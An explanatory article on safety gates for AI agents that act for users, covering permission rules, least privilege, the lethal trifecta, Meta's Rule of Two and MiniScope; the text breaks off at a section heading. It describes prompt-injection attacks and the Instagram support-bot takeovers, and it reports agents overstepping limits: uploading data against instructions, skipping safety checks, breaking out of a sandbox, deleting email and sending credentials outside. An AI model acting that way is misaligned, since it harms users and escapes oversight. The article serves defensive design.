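# Safety gates for AI assistants that act on a user's behalf

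## How an assistant acts, and where checks can stop it

An acting assistant is an AI system that takes actions in outside services for a user, as well as answering in text. It can read the user's email and calendar, send messages, book tables and spend money. The industry usually calls such a system an "agent", though the term has no settled meaning. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, gives a working description of an agent as a system that uses outside tools to pursue a goal for a user. A safety gate is any check that can allow, block or pause an assistant's action before it takes effect.

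Two large companies put such assistants into consumer apps in September 2026. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse*, the company's assistant, Muse, sends email, books travel, fills in forms, negotiates prices and pays at checkout with a single-use card number. It keeps working after the user closes the app, and it asks before it sends an email or buys anything. OpenAI followed on 29 September with dots, which OpenAI's *Introducing dots* describes as "always-on agents". CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* lists tasks including scheduling meetings, arranging travel, budgeting and writing software.

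Dots were first available on the more expensive ChatGPT plans. Thesis9's *Does ChatGPT Plus Have a Dot Now?* (2026) reports that OpenAI extended them to the Plus plan on 2 December, but not to Free or Go. A dot can now log in to websites with the user's approval. In the United States, it can also buy things through ChatGPT Wallet, which, according to oaoage's *dots* (2026), requires separate approval for each purchase.

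### The loop

Muse and dots run on the same kind of language model as an ordinary chatbot. Sataua (2026) explains in *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* that the difference is that they run the model in a loop.

A language model on its own only produces text, so it cannot open a calendar or move money. Developers therefore surround it with ordinary software, called a harness, which gives the model a list of operations it may request. When a task needs one of them, the model writes a tool call, a structured request to run an operation such as sending an email or paying a bill. The harness recognises the format, runs the operation and adds the result to the text the model reads next. The model then writes another tool call or a reply to the user, and the cycle repeats until the task is done.

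*Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, illustrates this with receipts from a business trip. The assistant transcribes each photo, identifies the amount and the vendor, and submits the expense. If the employer's system flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap, the model receives the flag like any other result and may respond by asking the user whether it should look up the expense policy before trying again. This step is not scripted, and that flexibility is most of what makes the assistant useful. It also makes the work hard to check in advance, because the list of tool calls does not exist yet when the user makes the request.

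The model only proposes actions, which the harness then carries out. Because the assistant's actions pass through the harness, the Frontier Model Forum calls it a natural control point for monitoring and enforcement.

### Connectors, access tokens and the Model Context Protocol

A connector is software that links the assistant to one outside service by turning tool calls into requests the service accepts. OpenAI calls its connectors plugins. They reach systems including email, calendars, Slack, Google Drive and project trackers (The Next Web, *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work, an agent built to finish the job*), and the user chooses which to connect. Voorhees (2026), in *OpenAI’s Dots*, found that his dot started with access only to its own virtual computer and asked for each further tool when a task called for it.

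The service at the other end needs proof that the user has agreed. An access token provides this proof. It is a string of characters that the service issues after the user signs in and consents, and the connector attaches it to requests in place of a password. A token can be limited to certain operations, such as reading mail but not sending it. It usually expires, and the user can normally withdraw it without changing the password. But a service that receives a valid token generally cannot check whether the user wanted that particular request. Veronica Rivera, a security researcher whom Sataua interviewed, compares using an agent to "handing someone your keys and a to-do list", where the risk depends on which keys.

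The Model Context Protocol is an open standard for how models communicate with outside data and tools. A developer can write one connector for a calendar, and any assistant that supports the protocol can use it. Anthropic created the standard and later donated it to the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation. Standards of this kind include controls that let users allow or restrict a tool for a single task. According to the Frontier Model Forum, how much protection these controls give depends on how carefully developers implement them.

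### A dinner on Friday

Suppose a user asks an assistant to arrange dinner with a friend on Friday and pay the restaurant's $40 deposit. This takes roughly four tool calls.

| Tool call | What the model gets back | What changes outside |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read the calendar | Friday's appointments | Nothing |
| Search the web | Restaurant pages with opening hours and deposit terms | Nothing, though the search terms leave the assistant |
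| Message the friend | Notice that the message went out, and later a reply | The friend has a message that the user may not be able to take back |
| Pay the deposit | A receipt or a refusal | 40 dollars leave the user's account |

The request also sets limits, most of them unstated. Its authorized scope, the set of actions and targets it permits, covers this friend, Friday evening and one 40-dollar payment to the restaurant they agree on. Paying a 60-dollar deposit at a nicer place, inviting a second friend or cancelling a Friday meeting to make room would each be overreach, an action outside the authorized scope, whether or not an attacker caused it.

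The limits of the scope can be unclear. If the friend can only manage Saturday, two users who typed the same request could well disagree about whether the assistant may book it. A model can fill some gaps in a plan by looking things up, but only the user can settle others. Anthropic trains its models to pause in ambiguous situations, and considers getting agents to pursue what users really want one of the harder unsolved problems in the field.

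### Four places to stop the payment

The assistant has found a free evening and a restaurant, and the friend has said yes. The model then writes a tool call such as `pay(recipient: "Trattoria Lucia", amount: 40, currency: "USD")`. The call is only text, so no money has moved yet, and a gate can stop it at any of four points before the user's card is charged.

The harness can first compare the call with its permission rules. A permission rule allows an action, forbids it or makes it wait for approval. Anthropic gives users this choice in its Claude apps, so someone can let the assistant read the calendar freely but require approval before it sends an invitation. For the deposit, the rule might allow any payment under 50 dollars, or hold every payment for approval. In either case, the user or someone at the company that built the assistant set the rule before the dinner request.

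If the rule holds the call for approval, a permission checker may approve or block it in the user's place. The checker is an automated reviewer, usually another language model. Unlike a fixed rule, it can compare the call with the user's request and detect, for example, that the user mentioned 40 dollars and the call is for 400. Its judgement can also be wrong. Dots have a gate of this sort. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) lists "a separate check before dots act" alongside Custom Rules, in which users set their own preferences.

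The harness can also require a confirmation request, in which the assistant pauses, shows the user the proposed action and waits for them to approve or reject it. A dot paying the deposit through ChatGPT Wallet would stop for this approval. The user knows best what the request meant, but can judge only what is on the screen. If the dialog shows only the restaurant's name and the amount, the user can't tell whether the account number behind the name is wrong.

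After that, the call leaves the harness with a token or a card number attached and is subject to any technical limits outside the model. A bank may cap the card, or a network filter may allow traffic only to listed sites. The bank, the company running the assistant, or the user set these limits beforehand too, and the limits apply regardless of what the model has written. On a card capped at 50 dollars, a 400-dollar charge fails even if the permission rule, the checker and the user have all allowed it. But the cap checks only the amount, so it would not stop a 40-dollar payment to a stranger.

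Products arrange these gates in different orders and leave some out. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, puts the technical limit first. Codex works inside a sandbox, a walled-off part of the computer, where most of its actions run without approval. The permission checker reviews only actions that would reach outside the sandbox. In an illustrative count of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use, 9,280 stayed inside. The checker approved 713 of the other 720 and rejected 7. After four of the rejections Codex found a safer route, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. Under manual approval, the user would have been asked about all 720.

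Those proportions depend on the kind of work, as Trębacz and colleagues point out, and they would be quite different for the dinner. Unlike a programmer's files, the friend and the restaurant can't be put inside the sandbox, so the two most important calls would both have to go outside it.

A gate also checks only the actions that pass through it. Microsoft found that its Azure SRE Agent, an assistant for engineers who look after cloud systems, could take an action blocked in one tool by using a different channel that skipped the check. In the dinner example, a rule on the payment tool would not stop the assistant from opening a browser and typing the card number into the restaurant's own website.

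### "Ask me first"

The user could add "ask me before you pay" to the request. The model reads this instruction with the rest of the text, which makes it more likely to ask, but the software doesn't stop the payment call if the model writes one anyway. With an enforced gate, the harness holds every payment call until the user presses a button, whether or not the model asked first.

Models follow such instructions often enough that the difference is easy to overlook. Microsoft's account of a year with Azure SRE Agent describes two cases where it became visible. In one, the agent had to interpret a screenshot but had no tool for reading images, so it found a free text-recognition service on the public internet and uploaded the picture there. Its prompt prohibited this, but the network connection was open. In the other, the agent was instructed to run five safety checks before shutting down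 a virtual machine. The logging service failed after the third check, and the agent went ahead with the shutdown because it remembered a case in which one had been safe.

Neither case involved an attacker. The report is one team's account of its own product, and it gives examples of how instructions fail but no figure for how often. In response to the upload, the team blocked outgoing traffic by default at a boundary the model cannot alter, so the agent can still attempt the upload but will not succeed.

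Attackers can make instructions even less reliable through prompt injection, which is text placed in content the model reads that the model then follows as if it were an instruction from the user. In the dinner example, the restaurant's web page might contain a line, invisible to human visitors, that names a different account for deposits. The model takes in the user's request, the words "ask me first" and the web page as one body of text, and the Frontier Model Forum traces the problem to this lack of a clear separation between trusted instructions and outside data. The Forum also applies the term to malicious text that users type in themselves, which is a smaller worry when the assistant is working for that same user. Developers train models to recognise injected text, and Anthropic adds monitoring and outside testing, but concedes that these measures together are no guarantee. An injected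 line may well lead a model to skip asking first, but it cannot press the button for the user or raise the limit on the card.

It can be hard for a user to tell whether a product enforces a check in code or only instructs the model to perform it. Anthropic's description of a harness covers both instructions and guardrails, and one of its examples is a harness with an instruction that Claude never submit expenses without the user's confirmation. A developer could implement this as a sentence in the prompt or as code that holds the call until the user confirms. The user would see the same request for confirmation in both cases, unless the model skipped the instruction in the prompt and submitted the expenses without asking.

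### Two ways to be wrong

An enforced gate can still make two kinds of mistakes. Its miss rate is the share of out-of-scope actions it lets through, and its false-block rate is the share of authorized actions it stops. A card cap that lets 40 dollars go to the wrong account has produced a miss. A rule against paying new recipients would stop that payment, but it would also block a genuine deposit at any restaurant the user had never paid before, and the user would lose the reservation.

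Making a gate stricter usually reduces misses but increases false blocks, which can inconvenience users and lead them to bypass the gate. In its default mode, Codex had to wait for approval even to make mundane network calls or run simple scripts. Trębacz and colleagues report that frustrated users switched to a mode called Full Access, in which the environment enforces no rules.

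## Why private data and the power to act raise the risk

A gate that misses one bad action in a thousand may be good enough for an assistant that can only look up restaurants, but far too weak for one that can empty a savings account. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* splits the risk of deploying an agent into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. The most damage an assistant could do, given what it can reach, is called its blast radius. Anthropic reports that better training and safeguards have steadily lowered the likelihood of failure, while the blast radius keeps growing because people give the models more access. The company now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services, which it would have refused to do a year earlier.

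Private data and the power to act each raise both the likelihood of a failure and the damage it could do. In the dinner example, connecting the inbox gives the assistant access to bank letters, medical results and password-reset links, which increases the possible damage. It also makes a failure more likely, because anyone who knows the user's address can now put text in front of the model by sending an email. The power to act removes a chance to catch mistakes. If a chatbot gets the deposit account wrong, the user still has to make the payment and may notice the error first, whereas an assistant with a card pays by itself. Each extra tool also adds another way for the model to make a mistake.

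Anthropic sorts failures by where they start. In user misuse, the user directs the assistant to do something harmful, out of malice or carelessness. In model misbehaviour, the assistant takes a harmful action that nobody asked for. The third source is outside attackers, who work through the web pages, files, tools and network connections that the assistant uses. Anthropic finds that more capable models make fewer plain errors but are better at getting around restrictions, and its own models have broken out of a sandbox to finish a task.

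The categories can also overlap, as when a careless user passes along text that an attacker wrote. In a February 2026 exercise, an Anthropic researcher sent a colleague a ready-made prompt that looked like routine work, and the colleague ran it. One step was to send the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside address, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Training a model to distrust web pages doesn't help against this kind of attack, because the instruction comes from the model's own user.

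### One hidden line in three systems

Suppose the hidden line on the restaurant's web page now tells any AI model reading it to find the user's latest bank statement and send it to a stranger.

A user who pastes the page into a plain chatbot to ask about opening hours risks very little. The model may well follow the line, but it has no access to the user's bank statements and no way to send one. At worst, the user gets a strange answer or a request for a bank statement, which they can ignore.

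If the chatbot can also search the user's inbox, it can find the statement and copy it into its reply. This is harmless as long as the reply stays on the user's own screen. But Willison (2025) points out in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that a tool that loads an image from the web or shows the user a link can send data out, because the web address can contain the data. So an app that seems only to read data may also be able to send it.

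An assistant that can send email can send the statement out directly. The model writes one tool call to find the statement and another to send it. The harness runs both with the user's access token, and the email service handles the message like any other from the user. The model might be equally likely to obey the hidden line in all three systems, but only in this one would the statement then reach a stranger without any further step by the user.

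### The lethal trifecta

Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", named this combination the lethal trifecta in June 2025. It has three conditions:

- access to the user's private data;
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any way for text or images that an attacker controls to reach the model;
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that someone could use to steal the data.

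When an assistant can read private data, takes in text from strangers and can send information out, an attacker can trick it into leaking that data. Removing any one of these three conditions prevents this kind of theft. An email account with permission to send can meet all three by itself, since it holds private messages, accepts text from strangers and sends mail.

Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers demonstrated such attacks, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft Copilot. The vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by closing the route through which data leaked. But a vendor can close only the routes in its own product. A user who connects a mail tool from one company to a web tool from another may recreate the trifecta, and neither company can detect it.

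Developers can't just train models to ignore every instruction that doesn't come from the user. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) argue in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that agents are often useful because they follow new instructions they find while working. An agent has to follow a tool's documentation to use the tool. The restaurant's page may say that deposits are due by Thursday through a particular form, and the user would want the assistant to comply. Such an instruction differs from an attack in its source and in how far it changes the task, and current systems have trouble establishing where an instruction came from.

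### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turned Willison's idea into a design rule. Until research makes it possible to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably, an agent may have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it can have access to sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally.

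Changing state means altering something outside the conversation, such as by booking a table or deleting a file. If a task needs all three properties within a single session, the agent should not work autonomously and needs supervision, through human approval or "another reliable means of validation".

Property B is broader than Willison's corresponding condition because it includes sensitive systems, and property C is broader because it includes changes of state. The rule therefore also covers harms that don't involve stolen data, such as a 40-dollar deposit paid into the wrong account.

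The dinner assistant has all three properties. One of Meta's hypothetical designs, a travel assistant much like it, keeps A and B and puts controls on C. A person confirms every action, such as a reservation or a deposit, and the assistant may open only web addresses returned by trusted sources, not ones it constructs itself. A designer could instead restrict A by letting the assistant read only messages from close friends. That would be safer, but the assistant could no longer look up the restaurant.

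An agent may also change configuration partway through a session. For example, it could start by browsing the open web without access to private data, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal files. Meta describes the rule as a supplement to older security principles and acknowledges that a design can follow it and still fail, for instance when a user confirms a warning without reading it.

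### Are any two properties tolerable?

Testing is most needed for an assistant that reads untrusted text (A) and can change things (C) but sees no private data. Meta writes that an injection reaching such an agent will have "no meaningful impact".

An assistant can harm someone without having property B, at least if B means private data. A version of the dinner assistant with no inbox, calendar or saved card could still read restaurant websites and fill in booking forms. If it followed a hidden instruction on one site to book every free table at a competitor under invented names, the competitor would have an empty dining room on Friday. No private data would leak, and the user might never find out. The same assistant could also post false reviews.

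Meta could reply that B also covers "sensitive systems", including the competitor's booking system. Then the assistant has all three properties and the rule requires supervision. But on that reading almost any system in which a change could hurt someone is sensitive, so A and C together are acceptable only when the agent's changes don't matter. Meta's own example fits this description, since it is an email agent that is safe mostly because it runs in a test environment.

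The claim is easier to defend if it is limited to the worst cases. Meta says it aims to avoid the "highest impact consequences" of prompt injection, and it lists spam among the threats the rule does not address. Removing access to private data rules out the theft of that data and limits the damage an attack can do. Whether the remaining risk is tolerable depends on what the assistant can change and whether anyone can undo those changes, which a count of properties doesn't capture.

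### The confused deputy

An attacker who plants an instruction on a web page has no access to the user's inbox, but the assistant does. If the assistant follows the instruction, it becomes what security researchers call a confused deputy, a program that uses its own authority for someone who is not entitled to it. SecurityWeek applied the term to a series of Instagram takeovers in 2026 and noted that the weakness is decades older than language models.

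Meta used an AI support assistant to help people who were locked out of their Instagram accounts. The assistant could start a password reset, which an outsider could not. Attackers opened a support chat, named someone else's account and asked the assistant to send the reset to an email address they controlled, which it did. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that the accounts of the Obama White House and the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force briefly displayed pro-Iranian images. Malwarebytes' *Meta’s AI support bot happily handed Instagram accounts to hackers* (2026) also lists the retailer Sephora and the security researcher Jane Manchun Wong as victims.

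Ian Goldin, a threat researcher quoted by Krebs on Security, compares such chatbots to human support staff, whom a persuasive caller can also talk into granting access. Meta, however, maintains in its *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, that the tool "functioned as intended" and that a bug in a separate code path was to blame. The bug kept the system from properly checking whether the email address in the request matched the one on the account.

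Both accounts can be true, but they suggest different fixes. Better training might have made the model suspicious more often, but a working check that the two addresses matched would have stopped every mismatched request, however persuasive the attacker. Meta disabled the tool and promised to fix that check before bringing it back.

The support system had all three properties listed in the Rule of Two, which Meta had published less than six months before the takeovers began. It took text from strangers, had access to a sensitive system and could change who controlled an account. The rule would have allowed this combination with a reliable means of validation, which the address check was supposed to provide.

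The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people as affected. The breach began on 17 April, and Meta discovered it more than six weeks later, on 31 May. The total is probably a maximum, although *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (Whittaker, 2026) reported it as a minimum. In the Nebraska letter, Meta calls its count of 37 users in that state an upper bound because some of the logins may have come from the rightful owners, and it presumably counted the same way elsewhere.

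Attackers who got into an account could read its direct messages and reach linked accounts. Two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, kept attackers out even after they had reset the password.

### The right data in the wrong place

An assistant can also do harm by sharing accurate but private information with a friend of the user. Suppose the user asks it to tell a friend that dinner has to start late, and the assistant adds that the reason is an oncology appointment on Friday afternoon, which it found in the user's calendar. A rule that checks the recipient would allow this message, and so would an access token that lets the assistant read the calendar and send mail.

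The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity explains what went wrong. It holds that a disclosure violates privacy when it breaks the norms of the setting in which someone shared the information. Whether it does depends on who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it was shared. A clinic may pass a diagnosis to a specialist, but mentioning the same diagnosis in a message about dinner breaks the terms on which the patient gave it to the clinic, even if the message is accurate.

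Separate apps keep many of these settings apart because they don't share data. An acting assistant combines medical mail, work calendars and messages to friends in one body of text, and the model has to work out which norms came with each piece. Muse's disclosure of a home address, covered in a later section, raises the same problem.

People do not always agree on what the norms are. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a performer asked an AI agent to send show dates to a booking agent. The AI agent sent the dates but added the venue, city, ticket tier and a short memo. A human reviewer counted the additions as overreach, while an AI judge accepted them as context.

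### Overreach without an attacker

That test comes from an October 2026 study by researchers at Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of North Carolina. They collected 44 documented cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user authorized and built 286 tasks from them, in areas including travel, finance and healthcare. For each task, they specified the user's instruction, what counted as finishing the job, and which specific actions were out of scope. An agent could always finish the task without overreaching, but no gate stopped it if it overreached.

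The team ran four models (OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Z.ai's GLM 5.3) in three harnesses, at low and high reasoning effort. This gave 24 combinations and 6,864 runs. The agents overreached in 19.2% of the runs. Rates for individual combinations ranged from 10.5%, with GPT-5.6 Sol, to 26.6%, with GLM 5.3.

The agents overreached even without an attacker. In 87 matched pairs of tasks, one version contained a malicious injection and the other an ordinary source of pressure. The agents overreached in 17.6% of runs with the injection and 23.5% of runs with the ordinary pressure, and the rate was higher with ordinary pressure for all four models and all three harnesses. The headline figure is weaker evidence of overreach without an attacker, because 118 of the 286 tasks contained an injection.

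Ordinary pressures, familiar from office life, can lead an assistant to overstep. An instruction doesn't make clear where to stop, an old permission still seems to apply, or the proper procedure takes more steps than a shortcut. Sometimes the model has so much material to process that it loses track of an early limit. Something like this seems to have happened when the agent OpenClaw deleted email that its user had told it only to review, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026).

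The researchers wrote their injections in advance, but a real attacker can watch one version fail and try another. The results therefore don't show that attackers matter less than vague instructions.

Higher reasoning effort barely changed the overall rate of overreach (19.1% against 19.3%), and combinations that finished more tasks did not overreach less. In another set of matched pairs, agents overreached in 17.9% of runs when the action would do direct harm and in 20.8% when it would not. That difference could be due to chance, so there is little sign that models reliably hold back when more is at stake.

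Agents that asked the user something before finishing overreached in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for agents that didn't ask. Zhang and colleagues warn against reading this as cause and effect. In about two-thirds of the overreaching runs where the agent contacted the user, it did so only after its first out-of-scope action.

The 19.2% comes from tasks that recreate situations in which agents had already gone wrong, and it is not an estimate of how often assistants overreach in daily use. The choice of tasks probably pushes the figure up, but the researchers counted only the out-of-scope actions they had listed beforehand, so they missed any others. The user was simulated, the accounts were artificial, and each run ended after about five minutes or 35 turns. The study did not cover persistent assistants, which include Muse and dots. An AI judge scored the runs and agreed with a human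 on 97 of the 100 runs that the human checked.

### How often injections work

The 17.6% is also among the newest figures on prompt injection and is far higher than some others. Anthropic's May 2026 account of how it contains Claude gives results for Claude Opus 4.7 on a benchmark from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them. VentureBeat reported figures for the older Opus 4.6 from the model's safety documentation, and these show how much the setting matters.

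| Test | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Four models, matched tasks (Zhang and colleagues) | 11.7% to 24.9%, depending on the model | Not reported |
| Opus 4.7, Gray Swan benchmark (Anthropic) | About 0.1% | About 5–6% after 100 |
| Opus 4.6, restricted coding (VentureBeat) | 0% | 0% after 200 |
| Opus 4.6, operating a screen, no added safeguards (VentureBeat) | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 |
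| Opus 4.6, operating a screen, with safeguards (VentureBeat) | Not reported | 57.1% after 200 |

These rates can't be used to rank the models, because the tests measured different things. Zhang and colleagues counted any listed overreach in a task that contained an injection, whether or not the injection caused it. Claude Sonnet 5 overreached in 17.2% of those runs, more than a hundred times the single-attempt rate for Opus 4.7, but most of that gap is probably due to differences between the tests. Opus 4.7 is also no longer current, since Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) introduced Claude Fable 5.1 in September.

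*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) gives a broader comparison, from a public contest in which 464 people made 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models. They succeeded 8,648 times, about 3% of the total. Some attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gray Swan has continued the contest, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds up to August 2026.

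An attacker's chance of success over many attempts cannot be calculated from the single-attempt rate alone. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 17.8% per attempt, an attacker would have a 99% chance of succeeding within 24 attempts. Yet about a fifth of the time, Opus 4.6 had still not been breached after 200, so the attempts were evidently not independent, and some of the attacks must have been much harder than others. Testers therefore have to measure repeated attempts directly.

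An attacker can also target many people at once. A hidden instruction on a popular restaurant's web page reaches every assistant that reads the page. If 100,000 assistants read it and each had a 0.1% chance of obeying, about 100 would obey.

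## Permission rules set before the assistant acts

If an assistant obeys a hidden instruction, the damage depends on which tool calls it can complete. Permission rules partly determine this in advance. Most are based on least privilege, a principle older than language models. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) describes it as access to resources with only the privileges a job needs. An assistant arranging dinner doesn't need to delete email, so least privilege would prevent it from doing so.

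A list of allowed actions is usually paired with default denial, meaning that the software blocks every call that no rule allows. If whoever writes the rules forgets one, the software blocks a legitimate action, and the user will probably notice. With a list of forbidden actions, a forgotten rule lets through an action that should have been blocked, and the user may never hear about it. The rules may have to cover many operations. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, counted 79 that Gmail offers to outside software and 247 for Slack.

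Models don't keep to least privilege on their own. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a 544-scenario test in which 6 of 11 models chose a more powerful tool than the task needed in over 30% of cases. A developer can't set the right privileges just once, because they change with every request. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that the Model Context Protocol recommends starting with minimal access and requesting more when a task needs it.

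### From a preference to a blocked call

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) divides permission systems into three steps. First, the user states a policy, if the system allows it. The policy can be a sentence in plain language, a choice such as "always", "once" or "never", a structured rule, or a program. Second, the system derives an internal rule by using the policy unchanged, translating it mechanically, or having a model translate it. Some systems don't ask the user for a policy and instead have a model predict the rule from the request. The third step is enforcement, where ordinary code, a model acting as judge, the outside service or the user decides whether each tool call complies with the rule.

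For the dinner, the user might write "pay the deposit, up to 40 dollars, and check with me if it's a bit more". If TL-4471 is Trattoria Lucia's account, the internal rule for payments could look like this:

```
allow  pay  if recipient = TL-4471 and amount <= 40 and time < Friday 20:00
ask    pay  if recipient = TL-4471 and 40 < amount <= 60 and time < Friday 20:00
block  every other payment
```

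The calendar, the web search and the message to the friend would each need their own rule. Code can apply the three payment lines without judgement.

| Tool call | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Pay TL-4471 40 dollars on Thursday | Goes through |
| Pay TL-4471 55 dollars on Thursday | Waits for the user |
| Pay TL-4471 400 dollars on Thursday | Blocked |
| Pay another account 40 dollars on Thursday | Blocked |
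| Pay TL-4471 40 dollars on Saturday | Blocked, because the rule has expired |
| Pay TL-4471 another 40 dollars on Thursday | Goes through |

The rule fails to stop the last payment. The user authorized one deposit, but the software checks each call against the rule separately and doesn't count payments. A limit of one payment would fix this if the software also remembered earlier calls. The expiry addresses a related problem: a permission that was right on Thursday is too broad once the deposit has been paid. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes authorizing each call correctly from maintaining least privilege over time.

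Two rules can also match the same action. Suppose the author had written the second line as "up to 60 dollars". The 40-dollar deposit would then match both of the first two lines. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, checks blocking rules first, then rules that ask, then rules that allow, and applies the first match. In that order, the user would get a prompt for a payment they had already approved. A narrower rule also couldn't allow payments to Trattoria Lucia if another rule blocked all payments.

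### How much one rule covers

The payment rule is unusually fine. Most rules that users meet cover far more, and each level of detail has its own typical misses.

| What the rule covers | Example | What it lets through by mistake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A whole account | "May use my email" | Deleting messages, or sending any of them to anyone |
| Reading against writing | "May read my email but not change it" | Reading medical letters and password resets to plan a dinner |
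| One tool | "May send messages" | Any message to any recipient |
| One tool with fixed arguments | "May pay TL-4471 up to 40 dollars" | A second payment, or a payment to a wrong account that someone put in the rule |
| One consequence | "Ask before spending money" | A booking that charges the card later, if the software doesn't recognise it as spending |

Access tokens mostly work at the upper levels. *Beyond OAuth* (2026), named after the standard behind most such tokens, argues that finer permissions from the service wouldn't solve this. A payment service defines its permission to make payments long before the user asks for dinner, so the permission can't specify Trattoria Lucia or 40 dollars. Those details have to be checked nearer the assistant, but often they aren't checked there either. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026), an audit of common toolkits for building agents,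 found that the toolkits control which tools an agent can use but don't, by default, authorize each call.

An assistant can also get around a rule for one tool by using another, as Microsoft found with its Azure agent. The University of Vermont warns that a control on Claude Code's built-in file tools doesn't automatically cover the command line.

Rules about consequences avoid this in principle, because they apply whichever tool the assistant picks. They are also closest to what users care about. Anthropic, for example, bars its browser assistant from making purchases, executing trades and permanently deleting files. But a person or program still has to recognise that an action is a purchase. That is easy when the assistant uses a payment tool and much harder when it clicks a button marked "Reserve" on an unfamiliar website, which may commit the user to a no-show fee.

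*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) also considers how much data a tool returns to the model, a level that this comparison leaves out. A calendar tool could return only that the user is busy until six on Friday, so the model could not mention the oncology appointment to the friend.

### Who writes the rule

Writing a rule as exact as the dinner example for every errand would take longer than paying the deposit. Users who do write rules tend to write very broad ones. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had by June written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. The company reports that 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed whole programming languages, which permits nearly as much. Anthropic published these figures to argue for automated review,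 and its users are programmers, but there is little reason to expect people who use assistants for everyday errands to be more careful.

The alternatives shift the work to software. Of the 21 proposals that Michael and Roesner surveyed, nine could use the user's policy exactly, two translated it mechanically, four had a model compile it from an explicit statement, and seven had a model predict it from the request or other context. *AC4A* (2026), by Reshabh Sharma and Dan Grossman, is counted three times because it offers several ways to set a policy. In one, the user types that the assistant may see July's calendar, a model turns this into a formal permission, and the user reviews the result before it takes effect. This review works only if the user can tell a correct permission from one that is slightly too broad.

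Users have the least to do when software predicts which limits a task needs. *Beyond OAuth* presents a system that derives these limits from the task's wording. In the paper's own tests, the system admitted every legitimate task and blocked every attack. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* objects that the wording can be ambiguous and that a manipulated prompt may produce broader limits than the user intended. Software can also generalise from a past decision, but *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a simulation in which a rule that suited one case did not always fit a later one.

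### MiniScope and the smallest set of permissions

MiniScope uses ordinary software, not the model, to decide how much access a task needs. The assistant submits a plan, and the software works out the smallest set of permissions that covers it. The user can refuse any new permission or grant it once, for the session, or always. MiniScope holds the user's real credentials and attaches them only to calls that the granted permissions cover.

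Finding the smallest set is not straightforward, because services define overlapping permissions. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 operations are covered by more than one permission. Suppose an assistant has to read an event and look up the calendar's settings. One permission covers the first task and allows 5 operations in total, another covers the second and allows 6, and a third covers both and allows 7. The counts for the two narrower permissions add up to 11, compared with 7 for the combined permission. MiniScope solves the general case as an optimisation problem, minimising the sum of cost(*v*) · *x*ᵥ, where cost(*v*) is the number of operations that permission *v* allows, and *x*ᵥ is 1 if MiniScope requests that permission and 0 if it doesn't. At least one requested permission must cover each planned call.

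Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on artificial requests for ten real services, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom. It added 1–6% to the running time. They also had 2025 language models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, choose the permissions instead, and counted the answer from MiniScope's own solver as correct. The commercial models matched that answer in 70–83% of cases and the open ones in only 20–34%.

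Zhu and colleagues ran the solver on connectors for ChatGPT and Claude and found six that requested more access than their tools needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested permissions covering 50 operations but needed only 32. It advertised only the ability to read email, but its permissions also allowed it to change and delete messages.

In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, between 18% and 60% of requests led to a confirmation, depending on how cautious the simulated user was. Grouping operations keeps that number down but also limits the protection. Once the user has granted permission to send mail, MiniScope will not stop the assistant from sending a bank statement to a stranger. Zhu and colleagues explicitly exclude such attacks and treat the gap as a tradeoff for asking less often.

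The "smallest" set of permissions also depends on what one counts. Permission to delete one thing counts the same as permission to list one thing, unless someone assigns them different weights. Counting operations also ignores how much data each one reaches. For Google Calendar, MiniScope ranks permission to read events in general as narrower than permission to read only public events, because the second supports more operations. There may also be more than one smallest set. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* points out that MiniScope does not discuss whether its optimum is unique. Two sets can both be sufficient with neither contained in the other, and someone then has to decide which kind of access matters more.

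### Progent and rules that change during a task

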